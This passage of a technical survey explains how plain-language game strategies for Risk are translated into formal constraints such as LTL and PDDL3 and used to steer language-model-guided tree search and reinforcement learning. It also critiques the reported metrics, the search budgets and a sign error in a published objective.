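Participants wrote their descriptions after filling in the form, and the instructions encouraged them to mention their goals and constraints. They probably reused the form's wording, which would make their descriptions easier to translate than those of someone who had never seen the form. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the model on strategies collected "in-the-wild".

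Cleaning the data probably has a similar effect. When a participant mentioned a constraint in the description but left it off the form, the researchers added it, and they also corrected mismatches in the other direction. This is sensible for building a consistent training set, but real users are inconsistent, so a translator that scores 5.53 on cleaned examples may do worse on what they write.

### Asking a language model for intent–constraint pairs

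Researchers can prompt a large language model to translate the strategy without training it for the task. Constraints-of-Thought, a method by Alrashedy and colleagues for guiding a planner with a language model, takes this approach. The prompt contains the rules of Risk, the connections on the map, the current position and the user's strategy. The model returns a series of steps, each with an *intent* (a short reason in plain language) and a *constraint* (a condition in a fixed format that a program can check). For the Purple strategy, one step might have the intent "Block the entrance from Red" and the constraint "Place 7 troops on Purple_E".

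A validator then goes through the pairs one at a time and applies three checks:

1. The step has a number, an intent and a constraint.
2. The intent is within the length limits, and the constraint fits the required format.
3. Where the program can tell, the constraint is feasible. The action has to be legal, for example, and the player needs enough troops for it.

The validator discards any pair that fails a check, but no check compares the constraint with what the user wrote. "Place 7 troops on Green_D" would pass because it is well formed and legal in the example position, even though the user wanted everything in Purple.

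The word "constraint" has also changed its meaning since the 2023 dataset. There, a constraint such as "have troops on Purple" describes a whole placement and leaves most of the choices open. "Place 7 troops on Purple_E" is close to an order, and a handful of such constraints fixes the entire placement. The language model has therefore done a good deal of the planning by the time the search begins. (The planner uses the pairs to limit which actions it considers.)

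The new format also lacks examples of prohibitions. The prompt's four sample forms are all actions to take: place troops on a country, attack a country, move troops, and add reinforcements. For the opening placement, the prompt also instructs the model not to suggest attacks or plan ahead, so "avoid Red for now" and "beat Black first" can affect the opening only through where the model puts troops.

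### What 0.82 and 0.81 measure

Alrashedy and colleagues report a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81 for the extracted constraints. *Precision* is the share of extracted constraints that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct constraints that the system found. If the user placed troops on Purple_E, Purple_C and Purple_D, and the model produces constraints for Purple_E, Purple_C and Green_D, precision and recall are both two thirds.

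As this example suggests, the researchers scored the constraints against the territories where users placed troops rather than the constraints users gave on the form, which the dataset also contains. The figures therefore measure how often the system named the territories the user chose, not whether it understood the user's conditions. A description often fits many placements. If someone writes only "I want a strong presence in Green" and then picks Green_B and Green_C, a system that picks Green_A and Green_C has followed the text but still loses marks. A system could also name the right territories for the wrong reasons. Because of this scoring method, the figures can't be compared with the 5.53 out of 8 from 2023.

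For comparison, the same team built a solver-based system that uses the older goals and constraint templates. Its troop placements had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 57%. This is consistent with the templates losing information that the intent–constraint pairs keep. But the solver system used a small language model to read the strategy, which may explain some of the gap, and its score measures finished placements rather than extracted constraints.

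### Temporal logic

Neither the templates nor the placement constraints can express "beat Black first", because it concerns the order of events. Computer scientists have a standard notation for such conditions, *linear temporal logic* (LTL). A formula in LTL is true or false of a whole sequence of situations, such as a game from start to finish. Besides "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), it has operators for time:

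- $\mathsf{G}\,p$ ("always"): $p$ is true in every situation from now on.
- $\mathsf{F}\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ is true in at least one situation, now or later.
- $\mathsf{X}\,p$ ("next"): $p$ is true in the next situation.
- $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ ("until"): $q$ becomes true at some point, and $p$ is true in every situation before that.

A permanent ban on Red is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{white\_in\_red}$. "Beat Black before attacking Grey" becomes

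$$\neg\text{attack\_grey}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{black\_beaten}$$

The "until" in this formula requires Black's defeat to happen eventually, so a game in which White never attacks Grey but also never beats Black violates it. A translator also has to decide how long "for now" lasts. The ban on Red might end when Black is beaten, when Grey's garrison there shrinks, or when the user says so. LTL can express the first two once someone has defined the facts involved, but the translator can't tell from the user's sentence which is right.

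### PDDL3

The other common target is the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), a standard input language for automated planners. A planning task in PDDL has two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and its effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Basic PDDL can specify the goal a plan must reach, but it can't directly constrain how the plan reaches it.

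PDDL3 added one. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, designed it for the Fifth International Planning Competition, with an eye to problems that have very many solutions or goals that no plan can achieve together. The sentence about Black and Grey looks like this:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime-before (attacked grey) (beaten black)))
```

This constraint means that Black must be defeated before White ever attacks Grey. A plan in which neither event happens satisfies this constraint but violates the LTL formula above, so the choice of operator changes what the planner may do, even for such a short sentence.

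PDDL3 also allows soft constraints, which a plan can break for a penalty set in the problem file. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes how a user can mark both goals and conditions on how the plan reaches them as either strong or soft. In an example from Planning.wiki, an online reference for the language, the penalty is 10 for failing to visit London before Glasgow and 5 for failing to leave a lorry at the depot. PDDL3 can therefore express the Risk user's strategy as "I'd rather beat Black first" as well as "I must beat Black first". The translator still has to choose the size of the penalty, which raises the same problem as goal scores.

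A formula can only mention facts that the planner tracks. PDDL3 constraints describe states rather than actions, so "attacked grey" works only if the domain file already includes a fact that becomes true after such an attack.

People wrote formulas like these before language models could. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-Level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah (2017) collected users' strategies and encoded them as soft preferences for a planner. According to Robohub's *Researchers add a splash of human intuition to planning algorithms*, the plans improved by 10 to 16% on average, depending on the type of problem. The researchers were still working on converting free-form descriptions into temporal logic without human help.

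### One extra sentence

Language models can now turn a plain-language strategy into goals and constraints, but they struggle with extra conditions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) added a one-sentence condition to well-known planning problems and found that this roughly halved performance.

The problems come from two simple worlds. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. In CoinCollector, an agent walks through the rooms of a house to find a coin. For each world, the researchers wrote 100 constraints, about 16 words long on average, and paired each with a problem. They sort the constraints into four types:

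| Type | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The starting situation | The red, blue and yellow blocks all start on the table. |
| Goal | The situation the plan must reach | All three blocks should end up on the table. |
| Action | Which actions may occur, and in what order | After moving the red block, move the yellow one immediately. |
| State | Which situations may arise along the way | No stack may ever be more than one block high. |

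Action and state constraints are the closest to a user's strategy because they restrict how the planner carries out the task, whereas initial and goal constraints change the task itself. For example, "beat Black before attacking Grey" is an action constraint, and "never have troops on Red" is a state constraint.

The team tested seven model versions: Gemini-3-Flash from Google, four from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model either wrote the plan directly or wrote a formal problem for a solver. The formal languages were PDDL, PDDL3, LTL and SMT, a general format for logical and arithmetic conditions. In some runs the model wrote the whole problem at once, and in others it first wrote the problem without the constraint and then edited it. These are the percentages of correct plans in BlocksWorld for three of the models, first without and then with the added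 sentence:

| Method | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written directly | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 61 → 28 |
| PDDL, written at once | 97 → 60 | 69 → 40 | 16 → 16 |
| PDDL, edited | 97 → 74 | 75 → 42 | 27 → 14 |
| PDDL3, written at once | 95 → 58 | 61 → 29 | 35 → 12 |
| PDDL3, edited | 100 → 61 | 61 → 32 | 33 → 17 |
| SMT, written at once | 42 → 24 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

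Gemini-3-Flash lost less than half of its correct plans, about two fifths in most rows and only a quarter when it edited PDDL. LTL was tried only in CoinCollector, where the fall was steeper, from 97% to 36% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 100% to 44% for DeepSeek-R1.

When a model writes the plan itself, the extra sentence may hurt by making the planning harder. But when the model only writes the formal problem, a solver does the planning, so most of the drop probably comes from bad translations. Some of these are syntax errors. After Huang and colleagues gave the models up to three chances to fix errors the software reported, the remaining mistakes were mostly about meaning, such as a missing or incorrect fact that the constraint needed.

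An example with rooms shows why such facts go missing. "Visit the corridor before the pantry" takes one short line in LTL, `(!pantry) U corridor`. In basic PDDL, the researchers' solution adds three new facts. Two mark the corridor as the room to visit first and the pantry as the room that has to wait, and the third records whether the agent has been to the corridor. The solution then changes the move action so that it sets this record and blocks the pantry until the agent has been to the corridor. For "beat Black first", a translator would similarly have to add a record of Black's defeat and make it a condition of every attack on Grey.

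PDDL3 mostly did no better than PDDL, and often did worse, even though it was designed for this purpose. Its weakest category was state constraints, where the researchers had expected it to have an advantage. They think the models' training data included too little PDDL3, because the models made more syntax errors in it. Once the models could edit and then correct their errors, the gap nearly closed for Gemini-3-Flash, at 76% for PDDL and 74% for PDDL3. A language designed for the problem may therefore still be a poor choice if the model can't write it reliably.

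Familiar words seem to help too. Another version of BlocksWorld replaces every name with a meaningless placeholder, so that "stack" becomes "action3" and a block becomes "object1". Without constraints, Gemini-3-Flash still wrote PDDL that led to a correct plan every time. With one constraint, its success rate fell to 31%, or 55% when it edited. Some of its success with constraints in ordinary BlocksWorld may therefore come from knowing how blocks behave rather than from reading the constraint closely. The names on a custom Risk map with continents called Purple and Red fall between these two versions in familiarity.

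The benchmark is also easier than a real strategy in one way, because each problem has a single, clearly worded constraint. The Risk players gave between five and six constraints on average, in paragraphs that also contained reasons, doubts and remarks about the other players.

### Splitting the translation into steps

One way to reduce errors is to split the translation into smaller requests. *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) translates instructions for robots through several requests to GPT-4o. The first replaces vague references with specific ones, so that "the rooms that have a bed" becomes a list of room numbers. The second asks whether the instruction contains any conditions beyond the goal. If so, a third sorts the instruction into what must be true at the end, what must never happen, and what has to wait for something else. The end conditions become a PDDL goal. GPT-4o writes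 the other conditions as a short Python program that adds them to the solver.

Guo and colleagues avoided PDDL3's constraint field because few people use it and language models rarely write it correctly. They preferred Python partly because one sentence can imply many conditions. "Don't touch the red blocks" rules out both picking up and unstacking every red block, on every surface, and a Python loop covers all these cases. When the model had to list each condition in a fixed data format, it did well on problems with few conditions but failed completely on most problems with many.

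The extra steps usually helped. In a small house with every type of constraint, the full method succeeded in 8 of 11 trials, while a version that translated everything in one step failed in all of them. But in a simple kitchen, the one-step version succeeded in all 11 trials and the full method in 10. With so few trials per problem, small differences mean little. The method also depends on worked examples from the same setting. For kitchen instructions that forbade something, success fell from 91% to 18% when the examples in the prompt came from block stacking. One typical mistake was to apply the opposite of the intended condition, which in Risk could turn "stay out of Red" into "stay in Red".

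*An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) involves the user in the translation. The system comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and one of its researchers, Julie Shah, also worked on the 2017 study with hand-encoded strategies. A language model first breaks the user's request into simpler, more explicit statements and explains its choices, and the user can object in plain language. The model then writes each statement in PDDL3, and a program checks the syntax. A different language model translates the PDDL3 back into English so that the user can check whether the meaning has changed. Finally, a planner produces a plan, and the user watches a simulation of it.

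The back-translation addresses a gap in the other systems. A syntax check can't detect a well-formed constraint that means the wrong thing, and most users can't read PDDL3, but a user who reads "White must never attack Grey" can notice that they didn't ask for that. Some errors may still go unnoticed, because the second model may describe the constraint that was probably intended instead of the faulty formula it was given. Favier and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and give no accuracy figures, so we don't know how often users catch such errors.

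### Is plain language easier for the user?

All of this effort assumes that people would rather describe a strategy in their own words than enter it in a formal way. Tambwekar and colleagues made this assumption in 2023 and said openly that they hadn't tested it. A study from the same university, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, did test it in a different setting. Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay, in *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, had 30 people plan ship routes in the Gulf of Mexico with three interfaces:

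- With manual control, participants steered the ship by clicking on the map.
- With menus, they chose from ready-made constraints, such as which places to visit and in what order, and an automated planner found the route.
- With plain language, they typed what they wanted. GPT-4 turned it into Python code that set up the same automated planner.

Each participant used all three, in random order. Participants watched a video of the target route instead of reading instructions, so that written instructions wouldn't influence their wording.

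| | Manual | Menus | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability rating (higher is better) | 73.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 30.1 | 26.4 | 15.8 |
| Travel time compared with the target route | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Attempts before accepting a plan | 2.67 | 3.13 | 1.90 |

Planning took about 27% less time with plain language than with menus. Planning was even faster with manual control, but participants who used it lost time later, when their ships stopped between destinations or got stuck on land. Plain language and menus led to equally good routes, as expected, since both used the same planner. The benefit of plain language was therefore that people could more easily tell the planner what they wanted.

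But the menus started at a disadvantage. They had no direct way to express two of the five types of task: going to the furthest location while following a rule about the route, and visiting everything on one side of the starting point. Ye and colleagues included these tasks on purpose, because in practice users will always want something the designers didn't foresee. That is a fair point, and "beat Black first" is an example of such a request for the Risk form. But the averages combine tasks the menus could handle with tasks they couldn't, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the menus covered everything.

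Plain language also introduced its own errors. GPT-4 produced an incorrect plan in about 5% of attempts, often because it took a list such as "Go to Fish A, B, C" to mean any one of the three sites. Participants could usually spot this mistake because they knew what the route should look like. Some said they preferred the menus, where they could see every setting that went into the plan. Ye and colleagues suggest combining the two by having a language model fill in the menus and add new entries when a user asks for something the menus don't include.

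The participants were copying a route someone else had chosen and could compare the result with the video. A Risk player has to work out a strategy and put it into words at the same time, with no target to check the plan against.

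## How do constraints steer the planner's search?

Once a language model has turned a strategy into intent–constraint pairs, the planner has to find actions that fit them. In Constraints-of-Thought, Alrashedy and colleagues use a modified Monte Carlo tree search. Ordinary tree search considers every legal action, but their version discards actions that fail a constraint before they enter the tree. This focuses the search on plans that follow the strategy.

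### The reduced action set

Let $A(s)$ be the set of legal actions in state $s$. A constraint $c$ is a test that each action passes or fails, and $\mathbb{1}_c(a \mid s)$ equals 1 if action $a$ passes it and 0 if not. The *reduced action set* contains the legal actions that pass:

$$A_c(s) = \{a \in A(s) : \mathbb{1}_c(a \mid s) = 1\}$$

In the position from the start of this article, White has 14 troops and 11 empty territories. If an action places between 1 and 14 troops on one territory, White has 11 × 14 = 154 possible first actions. Three of the empty territories are in Purple, so the constraint "place troops only in Purple" leaves 3 × 14 = 42 actions, while "Place 7 troops on Purple_E" leaves one.

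"Only in Purple" is a limit on every action, while "Place 7 troops on Purple_E" is in effect an order. A planner can't carry out two orders with a single action, so it has to take them one at a time.

### One rollout, step by step

A *rollout* is one pass through the tree. The algorithm makes one rollout for each constraint, and that constraint is the active one for the whole pass:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing the branch with the highest selection score at each node.
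2. **Proposal.** At the edge of the tree, the language model reads the current state, the active constraint and the user's strategy, and proposes several next actions.
3. **Removal.** A program drops any proposal that is illegal or fails the active constraint.
4. **Expansion.** The search adds the best remaining proposals to the tree as new branches.
5. **Scoring.** A formula rates the state that each new branch leads to.
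6. **Backup.** The search passes the ratings back up the path to the root and updates the scores along the way.

After the last rollout, the planner takes the best path from the root as its plan. In a revised version of the algorithm, a final validation step then deletes any action that breaks a constraint.

The selection score for action $a$ at node $v$ is

$$Q(v,a) + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N(v))}{1+N(v,a)}} + \mu \log P(a \mid s, c)$$

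$Q(v,a)$ is the action's estimated value so far. $N(v)$ counts visits to the node, and $N(v,a)$ counts how often the search has taken this action from it, so the square root favours actions the search has rarely tried. In the last term, which is new, $P(a \mid s,c)$ is the probability that the language model gives the action under the active constraint. $k$ and $\mu$ set the weights of the second and third terms.

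Suppose the search has visited a node three times, with $k = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$. It has taken the first action twice, with a value of 0.6, and the second once, with a value of 0.5. The first two terms add up to 1.28 for the first action and 1.33 for the second, so ordinary search would take the second. If the language model gives the first action a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the totals become 1.21 and 1.17, and the search takes the first action instead.

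The language model's preference never fades in this formula, however often the search tries an action. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, use a more common form in their planner for household tasks. They multiply the model's probability by a term that shrinks as visits accumulate, so the results of the search gradually outweigh the model's first guess. (The pseudocode in the first version of Constraints-of-Thought leaves out the language-model term altogether and adds $k$ as a constant, which can't affect any choice. This looks like a typing error.)

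For the Purple strategy, the model might extract three orders: 7 troops on Purple_E, 5 on Purple_C and 2 on Purple_D. The first rollout adds the Purple_E placement to the tree, the second adds Purple_C below it, and the third adds Purple_D below that. Only one action passes the filter each time, so the tree has a single path. The search can influence the plan only when a constraint allows several actions.

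### The Risk scoring function

To rate a placement $v$, Alrashedy and colleagues use the six goals and nine kinds of constraint from the form that Tambwekar and colleagues gave their participants:

$$V(v) = \big[w_1 g_1(v) + \dots + w_6 g_6(v)\big] - \lambda\,\big[c_1(v) + \dots + c_9(v)\big]$$

Each goal score $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and its weight $w_i$ says how much the goal matters. Each $c_m$ is 1 if the placement violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Two of the goals, for occupying many countries and for fighting opponents one at a time, are

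$$g_2(v) = \frac{\text{countries White controls}}{\text{countries White could occupy}} \qquad g_6(v) = 1 - \frac{\text{opponents next to White's troops}}{\text{maximum number of opponents}}$$

Two of the constraints are

$$c_1(v) = \mathbb{1}[\text{no troops on a required continent}] \qquad c_9(v) = \mathbb{1}[\text{troops on more continents than allowed}]$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is large enough that one violation outweighs all the goals together. Since no goal score exceeds 1, any $\lambda$ above the sum of the weights is sufficient.

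The weights can't be negative, so they don't capture what users want to avoid. A user who hated battles could score that goal at −100 on the original form, but the lowest weight the planner can use is zero, so it ignores the goal instead of avoiding battles.

### Four candidate placements

In a new, invented position, Black holds all of Yellow, while Grey holds all of Purple and all of Green except Green_B. Red, Blue and Green_B are empty, so White can place troops on eight territories. The user's constraints are "troops on Red" and "at most two continents". The user wants to occupy many countries ($w_2 = 1$) and cares twice as much about facing one opponent at a time ($w_6 = 2$). The other weights are zero, and $\lambda$ is 4.

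| Placement | Troops on Red? | At most two continents? | $g_2$ | $g_6$ | Goals only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Red: Red_A 7, Red_B 7 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Spread: Red_A 4, Red_B 3, Red_C 3, Blue_C 2, Blue_D 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Blue only: Blue_B 14 | No | Yes | 0.125 | 1 | 2.125 | −1.875 |
| Three continents: Red_A 5, Blue_B 5, Green_B 4 | Yes | No | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.375 | −2.625 |

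All Red and Spread remain. All Red ranks first because it touches only Grey's territory, while Spread touches both opponents' territory. If the two weights were swapped, Spread would rank first with a score of 1.25 to All Red's 1.

When placements are scored on goals alone, the two that break the strategy rank highest. The Blue-only placement ranks first because White faces no bordering enemy at Blue_B.

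### Before, during or after the search

A designer can apply the two constraints to this example at three points.

If the planner removes bad actions before they enter the tree, it compares only All Red and Spread. The size of the penalty then doesn't matter, and the planner spends no time on the other two actions.

If the constraints act only through the score, all four placements stay in the tree. A penalty of 4 still puts All Red first, but any penalty below 0.875 puts Blue only first. Some search methods adjust the penalty as they go. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that these methods are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only in the limit of infinite search, whereas a tree built solely from safe actions satisfies it whenever the search stops. This is an advantage for a planner that makes only a few rollouts.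 However, if every placement breaks a constraint, a planner that uses scoring can still pick the one that violates the constraints least.

The planner could also ignore the constraints during the search and filter the finished plans. In the example, if it keeps its two best plans by goal score, both fail the filter and the user gets nothing. Filtering also becomes less effective as plans get longer. Suppose the language model proposes an acceptable action 70% of the time at each step, independently. Only 2.8% of ten-step plans would then pass, and the planner would need 105 finished plans for a 95% chance of at least one good one. A planner that checks every step and requests another action after each failure would need about 14 proposals on average.

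*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that enforcing constraints while a model generates a plan can greatly improve the result. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, completed none of 100 household tasks, and only 1% of its plans ran to the end. Enforcing correct formatting alone changed neither figure. When the system also enforced the goal and what each action requires (such as opening a container before putting something in it), every plan ran to the end and 47% of the tasks succeeded.

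But plans that obey the rules can still fail. On another set of tasks, the same method raised the share of a larger model's plans that could run from 51% to 90%, while the share that achieved the task stayed at 40%. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Albinhassan and colleagues' planner solved under a third of the tasks with either constraints or tree search alone, and over 95% with both. The constraints ruled out impossible actions, and the search found which of the possible ones led to the goal.

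In these household systems, the constraints mostly describe how the world works. For example, a closed dishwasher can't take plates, whatever the user prefers. The constraints in Risk come from a user's prose, so the language model can also get them wrong.

### Dead ends

Checking each action separately isn't always enough. Suppose White, under the same two constraints, first places troops on Blue_B and then on Green_B. Both actions pass their checks, because White is on no more than two continents and still has troops left for Red. But placing troops on Red would put White on a third continent, so after the second action White can no longer satisfy both constraints.

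An early check can also be too strict. If the planner tests every partial placement for troops on Red, it will penalise any plan that starts in Blue, including Spread, which satisfies both constraints once it is complete. The scoring function has this problem if the planner applies it before all the troops are placed, since $c_1$ counts as violated until the first troops reach Red. But the planner can enforce "at most two continents" from the first step, because placing more troops never undoes a violation.

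A better test is whether the plan can still satisfy everything. Yidou-Weng and colleagues build this into the way the language model writes the plan:

$$P(\text{next step} \mid \text{plan so far, constraints}) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(\text{next step} \mid \text{plan so far}) \times P(\text{constraints hold at the end} \mid \text{plan so far, next step})$$

The first factor is the probability the language model would ordinarily assign to a choice, and the second is the chance that the finished plan will satisfy all the constraints. Once White has troops in Blue, a placement in Green has a second factor of zero, so the model can't choose it. Calculating the second factor exactly takes too much computation, so the researchers estimate it with a smaller statistical model. The estimate is still zero whenever no valid continuation exists, which preserves the guarantee.

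*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) applies the same idea to tree search for robots. Before planning, the method computes the situations from which a robot can still be certain of reaching its target without entering a forbidden state. The search then removes actions that lead anywhere else. Removing these actions only at the root of the tree kept the robot safe, as did removing them throughout, but pruning throughout usually earned more reward. On a 9 × 9 grid with a limited battery, it earned 904.5 on average, against −261.6 for pruning at the root. A planner that prunes only at the root can evaluate a safe first move using simulated futures that contain forbidden moves. In Risk, such a planner might choose an opening because it leads to a strong attack through Red, even though the user has ruled that attack out.

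When dice decide outcomes, a planner can rarely be certain of meeting a constraint. *Threshold UCT* (2024) discusses tree search with a limit on expected cost, where the planner usually updates the remaining allowance after each decision. If the user allows an average of 0.05 two-front fights per game, a move that adds an expected 0.03 leaves 0.02 for the rest of the game.

### One constraint at a time

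The filter in Constraints-of-Thought prunes throughout the tree, but it tests only the active constraint, so the expansion step doesn't ensure that the constraints hold at the same time. For example, suppose "troops on Red" is active and the search has reached a branch with troops in Blue and Green. A placement on Red passes the filter and enters the tree, even though it puts White on a third continent.

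The scoring function may catch this error, because "at most two continents" is one of its nine constraints. It can't catch a mistake in an order such as "place 7 troops on Purple_E", which isn't on that list. The design would be safer if it separated limits from orders, so that the planner could check all the limits at every expansion and take the orders one by one.

### As many rollouts as constraints

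Alrashedy and colleagues set the number of rollouts equal to the number of constraints so that more complex strategies get more search. With three orders and three rollouts, though, the planner can finish the placement only if every rollout extends the same path, which leaves no rollouts for exploring alternatives.

The planner also tends to get more rollouts when there is less to search. A single constraint such as "place troops only in Purple" leaves 42 first actions open in the original position and gets one rollout, while a list of five exact placements gets five rollouts even though it leaves nothing to search for.

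Other planners search far more. Sheng and colleagues ran 40,000 simulations for each step, although theirs took little compute and needed no language model. With language models, small budgets can work well. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method clearly beat ordinary text generation with 5 to 15 simulations. In the paper's own tests on school mathematics problems, the average accuracy of a standard tree search fell from 56.7% with a medium budget to 53.6% with a large one, because the search kept returning to the same few actions. A different selection rule removed the decline and reached 58.4% with the large budget. The low number of rollouts in Constraints-of-Thought is therefore not a mistake in itself. But Ugadiarov and colleagues also trained a model to judge unfinished answers, and they didn't need each simulation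 to supply a particular piece of the answer.

### When nothing passes

Sometimes every action the language model proposes fails the active constraint. In the first version of the algorithm, the planner then searches all legal actions for ones that satisfy the same constraint. This fallback is sensible because it keeps the constraint and only stops relying on the model's suggestions. The revised algorithm uses a weaker check instead, so an action can enter the tree without meeting the constraint that was supposed to guide the rollout.

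*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) handles an empty action set differently. The designer names a safe action in advance, and the planner takes it when the rules block every other action. In one of the paper's test problems, an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and the safe action is to listen for longer. In the attack phase of Risk, the equivalent is not to attack. The opening placement has no equivalent because White must place its troops.

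### Deleting actions from a finished plan

The final validation step in the revised algorithm can only delete actions from the plan. Suppose the plan puts 7 troops on Purple_E, 5 on Purple_C and 2 on Green_D, but the user wanted all troops in Purple. The validator removes the Green_D placement, which leaves two of White's 14 troops unplaced. Deleting an action can also break another constraint. For example, if the user also asked to hold at least three countries, the plan met that constraint before the deletion but fails it afterwards.

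The planner could ask for a repair instead. *SAGE* (2026), a household-task planner, checks each action with about 250 lines of hand-written rules. When an action breaks a rule, the program describes the violation in plain language, and the language model revises the plan. In the paper's tests, the model corrected plans more reliably with this specific feedback than with an earlier method in which a model writes free-form criticism of its own work. For the Risk plan, the message might be "Green_D is outside Purple; place these 2 troops in Purple", and the model could then move the troops to Purple_D.

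None of these checks helps if the constraint is wrong, because the planner then removes good actions and more search won't bring them back. *MetaAct* (2026) studies agents that learn their own executable constraints and test each one by replaying past experience before using it. Without this test, the constraints' coverage rose from 0.211 to 0.433, but part of the increase came from blocking correct actions. A similar test is possible in Risk when a user has already placed troops by hand under the same strategy. If a new constraint would have blocked the user's placement, the translation is probably wrong.

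### A bonus instead of an exclusion

Alrashedy and colleagues describe constraints that remove actions from the search, but their reward formula does something else:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{1}\{\text{constraint satisfied}\} + F(s,a)$$

The scoring function $F$ gives one extra point to an action that satisfies the constraint. If the filter has already removed every action that fails, all the remaining actions get the point, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the filter has let some through, one point may not be enough. In the four-placement example, "Blue only" leads "Spread" by 1.5 on goals, so it would stay ahead even if "Spread" earned a point for having troops on Red. The large penalty in $F$ makes up for this, but only for the nine kinds of constraint it covers. Excluding actions that break the constraint therefore depends on the filter, which the weaker fallback undermines.

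### The measured fall in branching

The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step of the search. Alrashedy and colleagues measured it in Risk for ordinary tree search, tree search with free-form reasoning, and their own constraint-based method. With GPT-4, it starts above 140 for all three methods and falls as the plan grows. Over the first six steps, it is more than 20 lower with constraints than with either alternative. With LLaMA, the difference is more than 25 between the third and fifth steps.

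A reduction of 20 from 140 is about a seventh, which is useful but smaller than the description of the method suggests. The 140 is close to the 154 pairs of territory and troop number in the original position. If the researchers counted such pairs, strictly enforcing "place 7 troops on Purple_E" would cut the count to one, and even "only in Purple" would cut it to 42. The measured figure may instead count the legal actions before the filter removes any.

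In that case, some of the drop could come from larger placements. If White starts by placing 2 of 14 troops on one of the 11 territories, 10 × 12 = 120 pairs remain. If White starts with 7, only 70 remain, even though no constraint has excluded any. A lower branching factor also doesn't show which actions were removed. A mistaken ban on Purple would remove the 42 of 154 first actions that this user wanted.

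## Can the strategy shape the reward or policy instead?

A planner that removes actions can't recover from a wrong constraint. The alternative is to keep every action and make the planner favor those that fit the strategy, usually while it is still learning to play. The planner can then depart from the strategy when doing so raises the score enough, which the user may not want.

### InstructRL

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, developed a method of this kind, InstructRL, for games in which an AI agent and a person play on the same team. A person writes an instruction once, before training. For each situation in the game, a program describes the latest events in words. A language model reads this description together with the instruction and gives each possible action a probability. The agent then learns by trial and error, and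 at each step it prefers the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s, \text{instruction})$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total game reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the instruction. The log of a probability is never above zero, so the second term is a deduction, and it is smaller for actions to which the language model assigns a higher probability under the instruction. Constraints-of-Thought uses a similar term to guide its tree search for a single plan, while InstructRL changes what the agent learns over many games.

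The deduction affects only which action the agent picks. The agent still updates $Q$ from the game reward alone, so $Q$ estimates how well the agent will do in the game if it keeps playing this way.

### How large the weight must be

Take the earlier Risk plans A (through Red, with a 0.62 chance of winning) and B (defending Purple, with 0.55). Suppose a language model that has read the user's strategy gives A a probability of 0.05 and B a probability of 0.60. With natural logarithms, B comes out ahead when

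$$0.55 + \lambda \ln 0.60 > 0.62 + \lambda \ln 0.05, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.07}{\ln 12} \approx 0.028$$

Like a fixed penalty, a weight that is large enough here may be too small in another position. The table adds the earlier position with winning chances of 0.80 and 0.50, and keeps the same two instruction probabilities:

| Weight | A at 0.62, B at 0.55 | A at 0.80, B at 0.50 |
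|---|---|---|
| 0 | A (0.62 to 0.55) | A (0.80 to 0.50) |
| 0.05 | B (0.52 to 0.47) | A (0.65 to 0.47) |
| 0.15 | B (0.47 to 0.17) | B (0.42 to 0.35) |

In the second position, B wins only when the weight is above 0.30/ln 12, or about 0.12. Plan A in effect has a penalty of $\lambda \ln 12$ relative to B, and the size of this penalty depends on the language model's confidence as well as the weight. If the model gave A and B probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40, perhaps because the user wrote vaguely, the threshold in the first position would rise from 0.028 to about 0.10. An action with probability zero has a log of minus infinity, so any positive weight excludes it, which makes a hard constraint the limiting case of this method.

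### A wrong sign in the policy-gradient version

Hu and Sadigh also adapt the method to PPO, a common training algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. This version uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The paper calls the term a penalty but prints the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)] + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{LM}})$$

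An agent that maximised this would earn extra for moving away from the instruction. With a weight of 0.05, always playing plan A would score 0.77 and always playing plan B only 0.58. The sign should be a minus. The paper's next formula, the loss that training minimises, correctly has a plus sign before the same term, so the error is probably confined to one line. The trained agents did follow their instructions.

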